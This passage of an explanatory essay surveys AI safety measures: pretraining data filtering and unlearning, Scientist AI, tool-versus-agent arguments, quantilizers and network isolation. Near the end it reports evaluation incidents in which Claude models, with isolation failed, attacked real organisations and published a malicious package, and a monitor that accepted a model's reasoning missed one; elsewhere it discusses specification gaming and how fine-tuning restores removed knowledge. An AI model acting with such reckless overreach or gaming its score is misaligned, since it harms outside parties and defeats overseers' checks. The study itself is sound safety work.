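4. The team made up for the lost text, so that every model trained on the same number of tokens, and trained new models from scratch.

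Filtering took about a day and a half on 80 processors and used less than 1% of the computing that training needed. The team also tried a stricter filter that used no classifier and dropped every document with two listed terms. It removed 8.4% of the documents in the main part of training.

A filter is a detector, with a threshold and a rate of misses. Suppose one document in 1,000 is hazardous. A collection of 400 million then has 400,000 hazardous documents, and a filter that catches 98% of them still lets 8,000 through. But a filter works under much easier conditions than a trip. It can take days instead of seconds, and developers can test the finished model before anyone uses it. They can also set the threshold low, because a false alarm only removes some harmless text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the classifier used in *Deep Ignorance* could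 catch 98% of hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous.

Developers still have to decide which subjects are dangerous, but they no longer have to predict who will ask about them, in what words or for what purpose.

### What the filtered models lost

The team measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP, a public set of multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for knowledge about weapons. Each question has four answers, so guessing scores 25%. But in the biology part, always picking the longest answer scores 46%, and the unfiltered model scored just over 50%. The ordinary score was therefore a weak measure of what the model knew.

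O'Brien and colleagues made two harder versions of the multiple-choice test. The first left out the questions that three other language models had guessed correctly from the answers alone, which left 868. On these, the filtered models did worse than the unfiltered model but retained some ability. In the second version, the model rated each answer separately and could not compare them, and the filtered models did no better than chance.

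The team saw no loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense or reading. This is encouraging, but the models were weak for their size, and comparing them cannot reveal the loss of an ability that neither had. The researchers also acknowledge that removing so much text could have effects that standard tests miss.

The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on up to 305 million tokens of text about the removed subject, over 10,000 training steps. The filtered models were more than ten times as resistant to this as models with the best protections added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on unrelated text restored none of the knowledge.

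O'Brien and colleagues do not think filtering makes the models safe from a determined attacker. The retraining used about one token for every 1,800 in the original training, and anyone equipped to run 100 steps could probably run thousands. They expect suitable text to be harder to obtain than computing power. WMDP and its accompanying documents cost more than $200,000 to make, and a collection of truly hazardous documents would probably be harder to assemble. Filtering therefore delays an attacker for a time that depends on the attacker's resources.

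### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

Filtering was much less effective when the user could give the model a document containing the dangerous information. The team used another language model to write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract, because they lacked the filtered facts but could still understand and use text in the prompt.

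The limit on the toxic-gas vessel, R ≤ M₀ + I + G, also applies roughly to dangerous knowledge in a model. Filtering reduces M₀, the knowledge in the model at the start. A prompt, an uploaded file or a web search adds to I, the inflow. Anything the model can work out counts toward G, the amount produced inside. A low M₀ does not keep the total low unless I and G are also small.

O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find the right paper can also read it, so the model adds little. This argument is fair for simple facts, but it weakens as models get better at explaining papers and combining them into a plan. A company that runs a model on its own computers can even benefit from the knowledge missing from the model, by giving vetted researchers a library of sensitive documents and withholding it from everyone else.

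The team also tried circuit breaking, a method applied after pretraining that scrambles the model's internal processing of a subject. It made the models worse at using hazardous text in the prompt, so it complemented filtering. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied hazardous text.

In another experiment, the researchers trained models on false biology rather than only keeping them ignorant. This brought no clear benefit and often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that even false biology made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

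Filtering also seems to work better on facts than on behaviour. When two other teams removed toxic and other harmful text from pretraining data, their models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a scientific fact is precise and comes from a small set of documents, whereas rudeness doesn't depend on any particular text. If they are right, filtering could keep a model from learning how to make a pathogen more dangerous, but it could not make the model refuse requests for help.

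### Anthropic's filter

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, tested a filter for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, report that it lowered a model's WMDP score from 33.7% to 30.8%. They call this a 33% reduction, because they count only the part of the score above chance:

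(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 0.33

The drop is much larger than the margin of error, which was 0.4 points on each score. But the model was so close to guessing before the filter that the result is weak evidence about a model with real expertise. At the chosen threshold, Anthropic found no significant loss on tests of harmless subjects, which included chemistry, biology and programming.

Choosing a classifier was harder than expected. The team scored six methods on a measure that combines missed documents and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. A large model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.96 when prompted with a description of harmful content, and a much smaller model trained for the job scored 0.94. The large model was too expensive to run on all the text, so the team used it to check the documents that the small one had flagged. Models trained with this two-stage filter answered slightly more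 of the weapons questions correctly than models trained with no filter.

Chen and colleagues suspect that their test documents caused the error. They had no labelled examples, so they asked a language model to write some, and these differed from real web pages. Designers of safety trips make the same kind of mistake when they test a detector only on dangers they have imagined. But Chen's team found the error by training and testing a model before anyone could use it.

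The team also suggests filtering out papers that describe how an AI system could deceive its developers or cheat in training. That might make a model less able to do these things, but it would probably not make the model less inclined to do them, given how poorly filtering worked on toxic behaviour.

Outsiders can rarely check what companies filter. Stella Biderman, who had the original idea for *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that the large companies could easily do such work but are "incredibly secretive" (*Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons*, 2025). She pointed to OpenAI, which has said it filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the training data of an open-weight model.

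### Filtering words instead of documents

Dangerous facts can appear in otherwise harmless documents. GPT-2, an early language model, learned some French from English web pages that quoted it. A filter that works on whole documents must either keep the French on such a page or discard all the English with it.

Rathi and Radford (2026) instead filtered individual tokens in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They used a classifier to mark the tokens, then either left them in the text without training the model to predict them or replaced them with a blank. The models were too small for tests of real weapons knowledge, so the researchers tried to remove medical knowledge and keep knowledge of biology. Their largest filtered models, with 1.8 billion weights, scored around chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss in biology or other subjects.

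Rathi and Radford express the effect of filtering as a slowdown, the ratio of the computing used to train the filtered model to the computing an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. For the largest model, blanking out tokens gave a slowdown of more than 7,000, compared with about 30 for removing documents. The computing needed to train a model well grows roughly as the square of its size, so a slowdown of 7,000 makes the filtered model about as good at medical text as an unfiltered one √7,000, or 84, times smaller, with about 21 million weights.

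The slowdown was greater in larger models, and a short calculation shows why this is less reassuring than it sounds. Suppose the error on medical text falls with training compute C as a × C^−b without the filter and as a′ × C^−b′ with it, where b′ is smaller than b. Setting the two errors equal gives

slowdown = (a′ / a)^(1/b) × C^(1 − b′/b)

The slowdown grows with C whenever b′ is smaller than b. With b at 0.10 and b′ at 0.05, multiplying the compute by 10,000 makes the slowdown 100 times larger, but it also reduces the filtered model's error by 37%. The filtered model can therefore get better at medicine even as it falls further behind an unfiltered one. A developer who wants to limit harm needs to know how much the filtered model can do, which the slowdown does not measure.

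### Removable parts

Filters miss some dangerous text, and researchers have looked for ways to make those misses matter less. Shilov and colleagues reserve a small part of the network for the dangerous subject. During training, text labelled as dangerous changes only the reserved part, which is switched off for text labelled as safe. Text with no clear label can change the whole network. After training, the developers set the reserved part's weights to zero.

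Once the reserved part has specialised, it also absorbs most of what the model learns from unlabelled text on that subject. The team showed this with children's stories in English and Spanish, treating Spanish as the dangerous subject. In one run, 144 million tokens of Spanish had no label. The rest of the network learned only as much from them as an ordinary model would have learned from 965,000 tokens, or 0.7% of the total. If an ordinary filter had missed the same text, the model would have learned from all of it.

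In a second experiment, the team trained a model on Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology. The model needed 5 or 6% more computation to reach the same general ability. The models in both experiments were tiny, with 64 million and 254 million weights.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to several subjects at once. Its model has separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Each can be switched on or off, giving 16 combinations, so one training run can supply a virologist, a security firm and the general public with different models. Filtering would require a separate run for each combination.

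The team measured removal by the fraction of the original training compute needed to reach the same performance on the removed subjects. With half the labels missing, its method reduced this to 0.60, compared with 0.85 for filtering. Much of a small model's skill at predicting virology papers is general skill with language, so 0.60 overstates how much knowledge of the subject remains. In tests of models with up to 5 billion weights, larger models with the modules switched off fell further behind ordinary models of the same size.

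Removable modules isolate dangerous knowledge without eliminating it, much like storing a toxic chemical in a separate tank. The developer still has the complete model, which someone could steal or switch on by mistake. Roland and colleagues also warn that a clean separation may be impossible where dangerous and useful abilities overlap. For example, much of the knowledge needed to make vaccines is also useful for making biological weapons.

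### Removing knowledge after training

Most developers would rather remove knowledge from a model they already have than train a new one. Unlearning methods do this by adjusting the weights until the model performs badly on the chosen subject. Further training can undo the change, sometimes even when the new text is unrelated to that subject. In the Wikipedia experiment, undoing RMU, a standard unlearning method, took about a seventh as much retraining as undoing the reserved-part method.

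Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, tried to combine unlearning with removable parts. They used models in which each layer contains hundreds of small sub-networks, called experts, and only a few process each token. They added eight new experts to every layer and trained the model so that hazardous text changed only the new experts and ordinary text changed only the old ones. They then deleted the new experts and used a light form of RMU to clean up what was left.

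The table shows scores on WMDP's biology questions for Qwen3.5, one of the three models the team tested. The further training used ordinary instruction data with the life sciences removed.

| Version | Before further training | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2% | 84.0% |
| RMU alone | 44.1% | 78.3% |
| New experts deleted after the further training | 32.4% | 42.8% |
| New experts deleted before the further training | 32.4% | 63.0% |

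Jin and colleagues emphasise that the score for RMU, the best of the nine unlearning methods they compared on this test, rose most of the way back to the original, while the score for their own method rose only from 32.4% to 42.8%. But their method's result applies to a developer who does the further training with the new experts still in place and deletes them just before release. The last row is a better guide to what happens when someone else downloads the finished model and trains it further, because the experts are no longer there to absorb hazardous knowledge.

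Deleting the experts without the clean-up had left the model at 62.9%, almost the same as in the last row. The further training seems to have undone the clean-up but not the deletion. The same happened with a second model, though not with the third. This supports O'Brien and colleagues' case for keeping knowledge out in the first place, since their filtered models gained nothing from unrelated text.

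The method also made the models less useful to legitimate users, such as medical students. Qwen3.5's score on a broad knowledge test fell from 82.4% to 77.2%. The cleaned version of another model scored 68.2% on biology and health questions, compared with 85.8% for a version treated with RMU alone.

### Skills that come from general ability

These experiments mostly tested models' recall. Filtering may do much less to a skill that a capable model can work out for itself, such as breaking into computers. Suppose a developer removes all the cyberattack material it can find from a model's training text, and the model's score on a hacking test falls from 90% to 80%. If the developer's previous model scored 30%, filtering has removed 10 points of a 60-point improvement, or a sixth.

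That comparison would slightly understate the filter's effect, because scores near the top of a scale can't vary much, and the filter doubled the share of the test that the imagined model fails, from 10% to 20%. Still, a model that passes 80% of a hacking test is dangerous in the wrong hands, and this one would be much better at hacking than its unfiltered predecessor.

Such a result is plausible because hacking probably depends heavily on general ability. A model that can read a large program, find its mistakes and keep working through a long task has most of what it needs to break into a computer, even if it has read little about attacks. In terms of the toxic-gas vessel, the developer would have reduced the stock of dangerous knowledge, but the model could produce more. A high score could also occur because the filter missed a lot of material or because the test rewards ordinary programming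 skill.

Cybersecurity may be an unusually hard case. Jin and colleagues lowered Qwen3.5's score on WMDP's cybersecurity questions from 57.6% to 28.2%, close to chance, but those questions test facts. A model could fail them and still find a flaw in a program by reading it. Biology probably depends more on facts that nobody can work out from first principles, such as which mutations appeared in a particular experiment, so filtering should work better there. That advantage could shrink as models get better at reasoning and at planning their own experiments.

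Removing hacking ability completely might require removing much of the model's programming skill, which is one of the main reasons people use such models. Refineries face the same problem, because petrol has to burn to be useful. A developer also could not use a score of 80% to support an inability argument, a case that a system is safe because it could not cause the harm even if it tried.

### An international assessment

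The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of AI safety research priorities by more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, describes careful selection of training data as the state of the art for keeping published models harmless after other people modify them. It also describes the method as expensive and error-prone, with a long wait before researchers can see whether a change has worked. It calls for developers to share filters for material such as bioweapon protocols, because no developer gains from training on it.

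The contributors are less confident about removing dangerous abilities in general, writing that the available methods are "not always reliable or competitive in practical applications". Unlearning can make a model safer but less capable in some good uses. Even the versions designed to resist retraining have withstood only several hundred steps of it when other researchers attacked them. The contributors also say that nobody yet knows which kinds of abilities can be removed by filtering.

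They recommend research on two other limits: using a less intelligent system when a task does not need a stronger one, and restricting what an AI agent can affect in the outside world.

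## AI systems that do not act as agents or optimise less hard

Instead of trying to filter dangerous knowledge out of a model, a developer can limit what the system does with it. One option is substitution, in which the developer builds a system that only answers questions, rather than an agent that acts on its surroundings to reach a goal. The other is moderation, in which the system still pursues a goal but does not look for the most extreme way of reaching it.

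### Scientist AI

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a system called Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They argue that an AI system can escape human control only if it has intelligence, goals and the ability to act, so removing any one of these would prevent most such accidents. Scientist AI keeps the intelligence but is meant to have no goals, and its only action is to give a probability. They restrict both goals and the ability to act because each property comes in degrees and either restriction may be incomplete.

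A goal here means a preference for one outcome over another. A chess program has a goal because its designers built it to win. A program trained only to give accurate probabilities has no goal, but it would acquire one if its developers penalised mistakes about one outcome twice as heavily as mistakes about another.

Scientist AI has two parts. One generates theories that could explain the available data, and the other combines their predictions into a single probability. Each theory gets a weight proportional to

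2^(−L) × P(data | theory)

where L is the number of bits needed to write the theory down, and the second factor is how probable the theory makes the data. Suppose two theories explain the data equally well, but the second takes three more bits. The first then gets 8/9 of the weight and the second 1/9. If the first theory predicts that an action is harmless and the second gives it a 90% chance of causing harm, the system reports

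(8/9 × 0) + (1/9 × 0.9) = 0.1

A system that used only the best theory would report zero. Averaging therefore gives some protection against a danger that the best theory omits, if another theory on the list includes it.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a system would learn. Ordinary language models learn to continue human text, which includes lies and self-serving arguments. The new design first rewrites its sources to separate claims from facts. If a web page says that a valve is shut, the training data record only that the claim appeared on that page on a certain date. The system then has to estimate whether the valve was really shut. Direct measurements, completed computations and proven statements can count as facts.

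A neural network then learns to give probabilities that fit these records. A second component suggests intermediate statements, like the steps of an argument, which can improve the estimate and show people how the system reached it. Finally, ordinary code determines whether to release the answer.

Crucially, training never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world. A forecast that a bank will fail, for example, can start a panic that makes the bank fail. If developers rewarded published forecasts for coming true, a system could learn to make forecasts that cause the events they predict. Scientist AI would instead learn from a fixed set of data. Its users could also ask what would happen if the system did not exist or had no influence.

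The 2026 paper proves that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. The reasoning is that a predictor could cause a catastrophe only by underestimating harm in many answers in a coordinated way, and nothing in training favours that pattern. In a simplified case where a catastrophe requires 20 wrong answers and each independently has a one in ten chance of being wrong, the chance of all 20 being wrong is 1 in 10²⁰. But if one hidden flaw can spoil all 20, the chance is that of the flaw. The theorem allows for this with a term for how common dangerous predictors are among those that do equally well in training. Bengio and colleagues argue that this term should be small, which is the step that most needs scrutiny.

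The proof does not cover misuse, or honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. It also measures safety against what an ideal reasoner would conclude from the data, and that conclusion may be wrong. For example, an honest predictor of this kind might have rated chlorofluorocarbons as safe in the 1930s.

### From answering questions to guarding agents

Bengio's team also wants Scientist AI to check the actions of other AI systems. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), an agent proposes to install a software patch, and the predictor would estimate the likely consequences before anyone allowed the installation. The design compares the odds of a named harm if the agent acts with the odds if it does nothing, and blocks the action if the natural logarithm of their ratio exceeds a preset threshold. If acting raises the chance of harm from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, the odds grow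 about tenfold and the logarithm is about 2.3.

This is a trip with a much more intelligent sensor. It could recognise dangers that no simple rule describes, but people still have to specify the harms and choose the threshold, and its predictions have to include the danger. Used this way, Scientist AI detects hazards in another system, which remains an agent. *AI Safety* therefore recommends combining it with independent checks and operational controls.

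Bengio launched the organisation LawZero in June 2025 to develop the design, with $40 million from philanthropic donors, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. On 16 September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany would provide up to 300 million Canadian dollars. Funding and theory are further along than the system itself. The 2026 paper specifies what converting text into claims and facts must achieve but gives no completed algorithm for it. The 2025 paper acknowledges that researchers had tried the proposed methods for generating theories only in specialised fields, with theories short enough for a small network to produce.

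The 2025 plan would first adapt an existing large model into a guardrail, then train a Scientist AI from scratch. The first step is faster, but the existing model has already learned to imitate people, which the full design is meant to avoid. Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026) presents the project mainly as a way to watch and block models that companies already run.

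### Many services instead of one agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler suggested that society could get the benefits of very advanced AI from many separate services instead of a powerful agent. Each service would do a limited task with limited time and resources. For a bridge design, one service could propose plans, another look for weaknesses and a third estimate costs, while people chose among the results. Other services could help develop new ones. The collection might be extremely capable without any part of it having a long-term goal.

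Limiting each service does not limit what the services can do together. Somebody could connect a planning service to one that writes software and another that runs it, then send the results back to the planner. The combination would be an agent even though none of the services is one on its own. The small vessel of toxic gas had the same weakness once a valve connected it to a larger tank.

Drexler did not think his proposal made agents harmless. The comment *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes him as writing, "My intention is not to disregard agent-focused concerns". It also argues that anyone who can build safe, capable AI from such tools can probably use the same methods to build a dangerous agent. This seems right, but the same objection applies to most advances in AI. A society that relied on limited services would still have fewer agents that could go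 wrong by accident.

### Two properties out of three

In his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, argues that governments should stop companies from combining high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence in one system. A program that predicts protein shapes can be extremely good at its job but is neither general nor autonomous. A self-driving car acts on its own, but only on roads. A chatbot can discuss almost anything but leaves people to act on its answers. Aguirre would allow such systems because none of them combines all three properties.

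This limit would not require anyone to predict how an autonomous, general and highly intelligent system might fail. But regulators would have to measure these three properties and decide how much of each to allow. The properties are also hard to keep separate, because a short program that carries out a chatbot's suggestions can make the chatbot autonomous.

Aguirre therefore also proposes a cap on the computing power used to train and run any AI system, because computing power is easier to measure. His suggested limit for training is 10²⁷ arithmetic operations. The cap has the same weakness as a limit on the mass of a toxic chemical, since the harm from each unit can change. If better methods halved the computing needed for a given ability every year, then after five years a developer could stay under the cap and still achieve what originally took 32 times the limit, so regulators would have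 to keep lowering it.

### Why tools tend to become agents

The best-known argument against relying on such systems is in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, where the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools and outcompete them in the market. If he is right, developers will have strong reasons to give up the safer design even when it works.

The economic argument starts from the delay caused by having a person approve each action. Suppose an AI takes an hour to prepare a decision and a person takes a minute to check it. If the AI's part shrinks to one second, the whole process takes 61 seconds with the check and one second without it. More generally, if people account for a fraction h of the original time, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/h times faster. Gwern gives the example of a trading firm in which a person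 causes half of the delay, so its system can never become more than twice as fast. People also lose practice as they do less of the work, and their checks become less useful.

His second argument is that acting helps a system learn. An agent can choose which data to study, what experiment to run next and how long to work on a hard question, while a tool has to use whatever its designers supply. An agent can also do everything a tool can by limiting itself to answering questions. With enough training, it should therefore do at least as well as the tool on any task, and better when action helps.

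One reply is that current models get most of their ability from learning to predict a fixed body of text. The part that makes them act may be a fairly small addition, in which case developers could keep the intelligence without the agency. A second reply is that Gwern's examples cover very different kinds of action. A program that chooses its own training examples does not need a bank account or control of a factory. Trading programs already act without a person approving each trade, but their owners tightly limit what they can do. This supports limiting a system's actions even if people have to give up approving each one.

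Gwern concedes that laws and the fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents. But convenience can outweigh such fears, as it did when American bomb designers switched to sealed weapons. The market argument has held up well for AI. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, points out that companies are trying to make their models more agent-like because customers want that. By September 2026, Bengio was discussing incidents in which agents had pursued "goals nobody had specified", including cyberattacks (*Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*). The claim that agents learn better is harder to judge, since today's agents began as text predictors.

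A tool can also lead its owner to turn it into an agent. *Tools want to become agents* describes someone asking an AI for the best plan that uses the available resources. The AI is one of those resources and may be the most powerful, so the best plan may be to let it carry out the work. The tool only has to answer correctly and the owner to follow the answer, even if the tool has no wish to become an agent.

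Scientist AI has the same weakness. Bengio and colleagues warn that a user could repeatedly ask it what an agent would do to reach a goal, act on its answers and report the results back. They propose that a second copy of Scientist AI check for such use. They do not think technical measures are enough, so they also call for laws and international treaties.

### Optimising less hard

Some tasks need a system that pursues a goal, and developers rarely specify everything they care about. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of an AI system told to make money on the stock market, which might accidentally cause a crash because its goal does not penalise one. The harder such a system searches, the more likely it is to find a plan that scores extremely well for a reason its designers did not foresee.

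Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a way to limit this in *Quantilizers*, a 2016 workshop paper. The designer starts with a base distribution, which lists possible actions and gives each a probability. These could be the actions a careful person might take, weighted by how likely that person is to take them. The system ranks the actions by how well they serve its goal, keeps the best fraction q of the distribution, and picks at random from what remains. If q is 0.01, it picks from the top 1%. If q is 1, it imitates the base distribution, and as q approaches zero, it becomes an ordinary maximiser that considers only actions on the list.

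Let γ(a) be the probability of action a in the base distribution and π(a) the probability that the quantilizer picks it. The quantilizer discards everything outside the top fraction and scales up the rest so that the probabilities again add up to 1. An action in the top fraction therefore has π(a) = γ(a)/q, and one outside it has π(a) = 0. An action that falls across the boundary gets something in between. For every action,

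π(a) ≤ γ(a) / q

Now let c(a) be any cost that is never negative, such as the number of people an action would injure. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

Σ π(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ γ(a) c(a)

The left side is the quantilizer's expected harm, and the sum on the right is the expected harm from sampling actions from the base distribution. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 can therefore do at most 100 times as much expected harm as the people whose behaviour the base distribution models.

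The proof assumes nothing about the cost function except that it is not negative, so nobody has to know the costs, list the bad actions or recognise one when the system picks it. In this way the result closely resembles the physical bound on the vessel of toxic gas, with the factor 1/q as the limit instead of the mass of gas.

Suppose the base distribution contains 1,000 equally likely plans, and only the highest-scoring one would cause an unforeseen disaster. A maximiser always picks that plan. A quantilizer with q set to 0.01 picks at random from the ten highest-scoring plans, so it causes the disaster one time in ten. Drawing from the base distribution would cause it one time in 1,000, so the quantilizer is 100 times as likely to cause the disaster, which is the most the bound allows.

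No other method with the same guarantee gets a higher expected score than a quantilizer. If a cost falls on only one action, a, a system must pick a with probability at most γ(a)/q to satisfy the bound. Since this limit applies to every action, a system maximises its expected score by giving the highest-scoring actions as much probability as the limit allows, which is what a quantilizer does.

A gas vessel also limits the size of the worst accident, but a quantilizer limits only the average harm and can still choose a catastrophic plan if the base distribution includes one.

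### When the system acts many times

The table shows how the guarantee weakens as q falls, assuming that one action in a million from the base distribution leads to disaster. The second column gives the chosen action's average score, in standard deviations above the base distribution's average, if the scores of the possible actions follow a bell curve.

| q | Average gain in score | Highest possible disaster rate per action | Most disasters to expect in 10,000 actions |
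|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 | 2.7 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 3.4 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 |

With q at 0.01, the bound allows one expected disaster in 10,000 actions, so over that many actions it does not limit the chance of a disaster. If each action carried the highest allowed risk independently of the others, the chance of at least one disaster would be 63%. Over the same number of actions, someone acting from the base distribution would face a chance of about 1%. A system that makes thousands of decisions a day could reach 10,000 actions within a week.

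The table also shows that as optimisation gets harder, each tenfold increase in the allowed risk brings a smaller gain. Lowering q from 1 to 0.1 allows ten times the risk and gains 1.8 standard deviations. The next two tenfold increases gain only 0.9 and 0.7.

The guarantee weakens much faster when harm comes from a combination of actions. For example, a system that orders chemicals for a laboratory might place two orders that are harmless on their own but dangerous together. If it chooses each order separately from the top 1% of options, each can be 100 times as likely as before, so the dangerous pair can be 10,000 times as likely. For a combination of ten actions, the factor is 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰.

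The designer can avoid this by having the system choose a complete plan at once. The factor then stays at 100, even for harm that depends on how the steps combine. But good plans are harder to find this way, because few long plans are excellent at every step. Suppose a plan has 100 independent steps whose scores follow the same bell curve. Choosing each step from its own top 1% raises the plan's expected total score by about 270 times the standard deviation of a single step, while choosing from the top 1% of whole plans raises it by about 27 times.

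### Finding actions to trust

The strength of the guarantee depends on the base distribution. MIRI suggests using the actions a person would be likely to take, but nobody can write down those probabilities directly. A developer could instead train a model on examples of human behaviour, draw 100 plans from it and keep the one with the highest score. The chance that any given plan is among the 100 is at most 100 times its probability in a single draw, so this procedure has the same bound as a quantilizer with q = 0.01.

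However, the bound then applies to the model's behaviour, which may be worse than that of the people it imitates. If the model makes harmful actions ten times as likely as people do, the limit becomes 1,000 times the human level of harm. If people would never take some catastrophic action but the model gives it a small probability, human behaviour sets no limit. A language model trained on the internet has also learned from fraudsters and hackers. Filtering the training data could make their methods rarer in the base distribution.

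Even with perfect examples, a developer would struggle to prove that fewer than one action in a million leads to disaster. That would take about three million trials without a disaster, as it would for the nuclear weapons standard. A rare harm that takes years to appear might be missing from the record.

Ordinary human actions can also have large effects, both good and bad. Building a road may prevent some deaths and cause others, and people accept the harm because of the benefits. A quantilizer that ranks plans only by travel time could multiply the harm without preserving the benefits that its score leaves out. MIRI lists such cases, and repeated decisions, among the method's main weaknesses.

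Finally, trusted human behaviour may contain too few good solutions to a problem that people cannot solve. If one human plan in a billion would work, a quantilizer must sample from about the top billionth of plans to find it reliably, and could then do a billion times as much expected harm as the human behaviour it draws on. Quantilizers are therefore best suited to tasks that people already do fairly well.

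### Experiments with games

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested quantilization on three computer games, giving each system a score that differed from what he wanted it to do. In one, a car had to reach a finish line, but the score rewarded it for moving to the right. In another, a simulated robot had to hop forwards, but the score rewarded it for leaning forwards. The third was a pinball game in which a player could collect points indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which Carey counted as cheating.

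He collected examples of people playing, ranked them by the faulty score, and trained quantilizers to imitate the best. For comparison, he trained one system to imitate all the examples and another to maximise the score. The maximisers exploited the faulty score in all three games. The car stayed on the hill to the right, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball player trapped the ball. The quantilizers did better than the maximisers at the intended task every time.

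The quantilizers' results against plain imitation were much weaker. Carey reports in his summary that they outperformed the alternatives on these tasks, but his detailed results show a clear improvement over imitation only in the hopping game, with q at 0.01. In the other two games, they did somewhat worse than imitation. The theory guaranteed their performance only in pinball, because the faulty score there could overstate how well a player was doing but never understate it. Carey proves that if a score can also understate performance without limit, only plain imitation keeps a guarantee.

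He also examines the more common approach of rewarding a system partly for its score and partly for acting like people. If the score is high enough, such a system may still choose an action that no person in the examples took, so its losses have no limit. A quantilizer gives that action a probability of zero.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) proves a related result about faulty reward measurements. An agent explores every available state, then settles in one picked at random from those with a high reported reward. If the reported reward is false in only a small fraction of the states, the agent loses little on average. The designers do not need to know which states are faulty, but they need good reason to believe that few are.

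These results are far from a working safeguard for a powerful AI system, and the reference page *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. Carey's trained systems only approximated the method, because they learned from examples instead of drawing directly from a known distribution. A shortage of examples may explain part of the pattern in his results, since the top 1% left about 38 to imitate in the hopping game but only nine in the car game and four in pinball.

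## Cutting off an AI system's access to networks and tools

A developer can also limit what an AI system can reach without changing its knowledge or goals. An AI agent acts through tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs its code, and uses credentials, such as passwords and digital keys, to get into other systems. Without a network connection, the agent cannot attack an outside computer, whether it has a bad goal, has misread its instructions or has failed in a way nobody foresaw.

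This kind of barrier resembles the steel containment around a reactor, which holds in steam from any broken pipe. The radioactive material stays inside and can escape through a hole in the steel. A model behind a barrier likewise keeps all its dangerous abilities. The chance that a test run harms someone outside is

p × h

where p is the chance that the run has a way out, and h the chance that the model does harm if it has one. Isolation lowers p and leaves h alone.

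The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, unintentionally measured h for one model and one task. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes the exercise, in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately switched on internet access, and the model ran without its usual safeguards against cyberattacks. In 9 of 43 runs, or 21%, it took actions beyond the exercise that affected real people and organisations. If a tester repeated this offline but left one run in 1,000 connected by mistake, harm would fall to about one run in 4,800, but a laboratory that did 100,000 runs would still expect about 21 cases. The institute no longer provides internet access as standard.

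### Absent, blocked or monitored

If a computer has no cable or radio link to the outside, nobody can connect it by changing a setting. Having no such link is the nearest equivalent to the IAEA's category A, in which nothing moves or has to start.

More often the link exists and software blocks it. The software can block all traffic by default, so that nobody has to judge what the agent is doing. If it blocks only listed addresses, the list must include every dangerous one. Either way, the settings must be correct and the software free of flaws that an agent can exploit. An administrator can also open the link with one command, on purpose or by accident.

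A monitor works differently. It is a trip, which watches the agent's behaviour and stops the agent only when it recognises a sign that something is wrong.

Developers can rarely remove every connection. A large model runs on a cluster of specialised processors, while its commands usually run in a sandbox, a separate virtual computer meant to contain their effects. The cluster and the sandbox have to exchange messages, so even a well-isolated sandbox has at least one opening.

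### A connection nobody knew about

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests. The company added a fourth incident in its September assessment. An outside partner had built all the exercises, in which the model had to retrieve a secret from a target machine.

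Anthropic found that a misconfiguration had left the internet open to the model during testing, even though the prompts described a simulation without internet access. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), the misconfiguration resulted from a misunderstanding between the company and its partner. The four incidents comprised seven runs, each with about 10 to 34 hours of active work. In the most serious incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target.

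Anthropic believes that none of this would have happened if the isolation had worked as intended. It also concluded that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. These findings are compatible, since the models' recklessness was already a hazard and the failed isolation exposed it.

The false statement in the prompts may have weakened a second protection, the model's own caution, because a model told it is offline has reason to take a real website for a fake one. When Anthropic later tried its monitors on the records, one type missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that the systems were simulated. Anthropic's newer monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught such behaviour. The barrier, the model's caution and one of the monitors were supposed to be separate layers, but a single wrong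 belief about the network could defeat all three.

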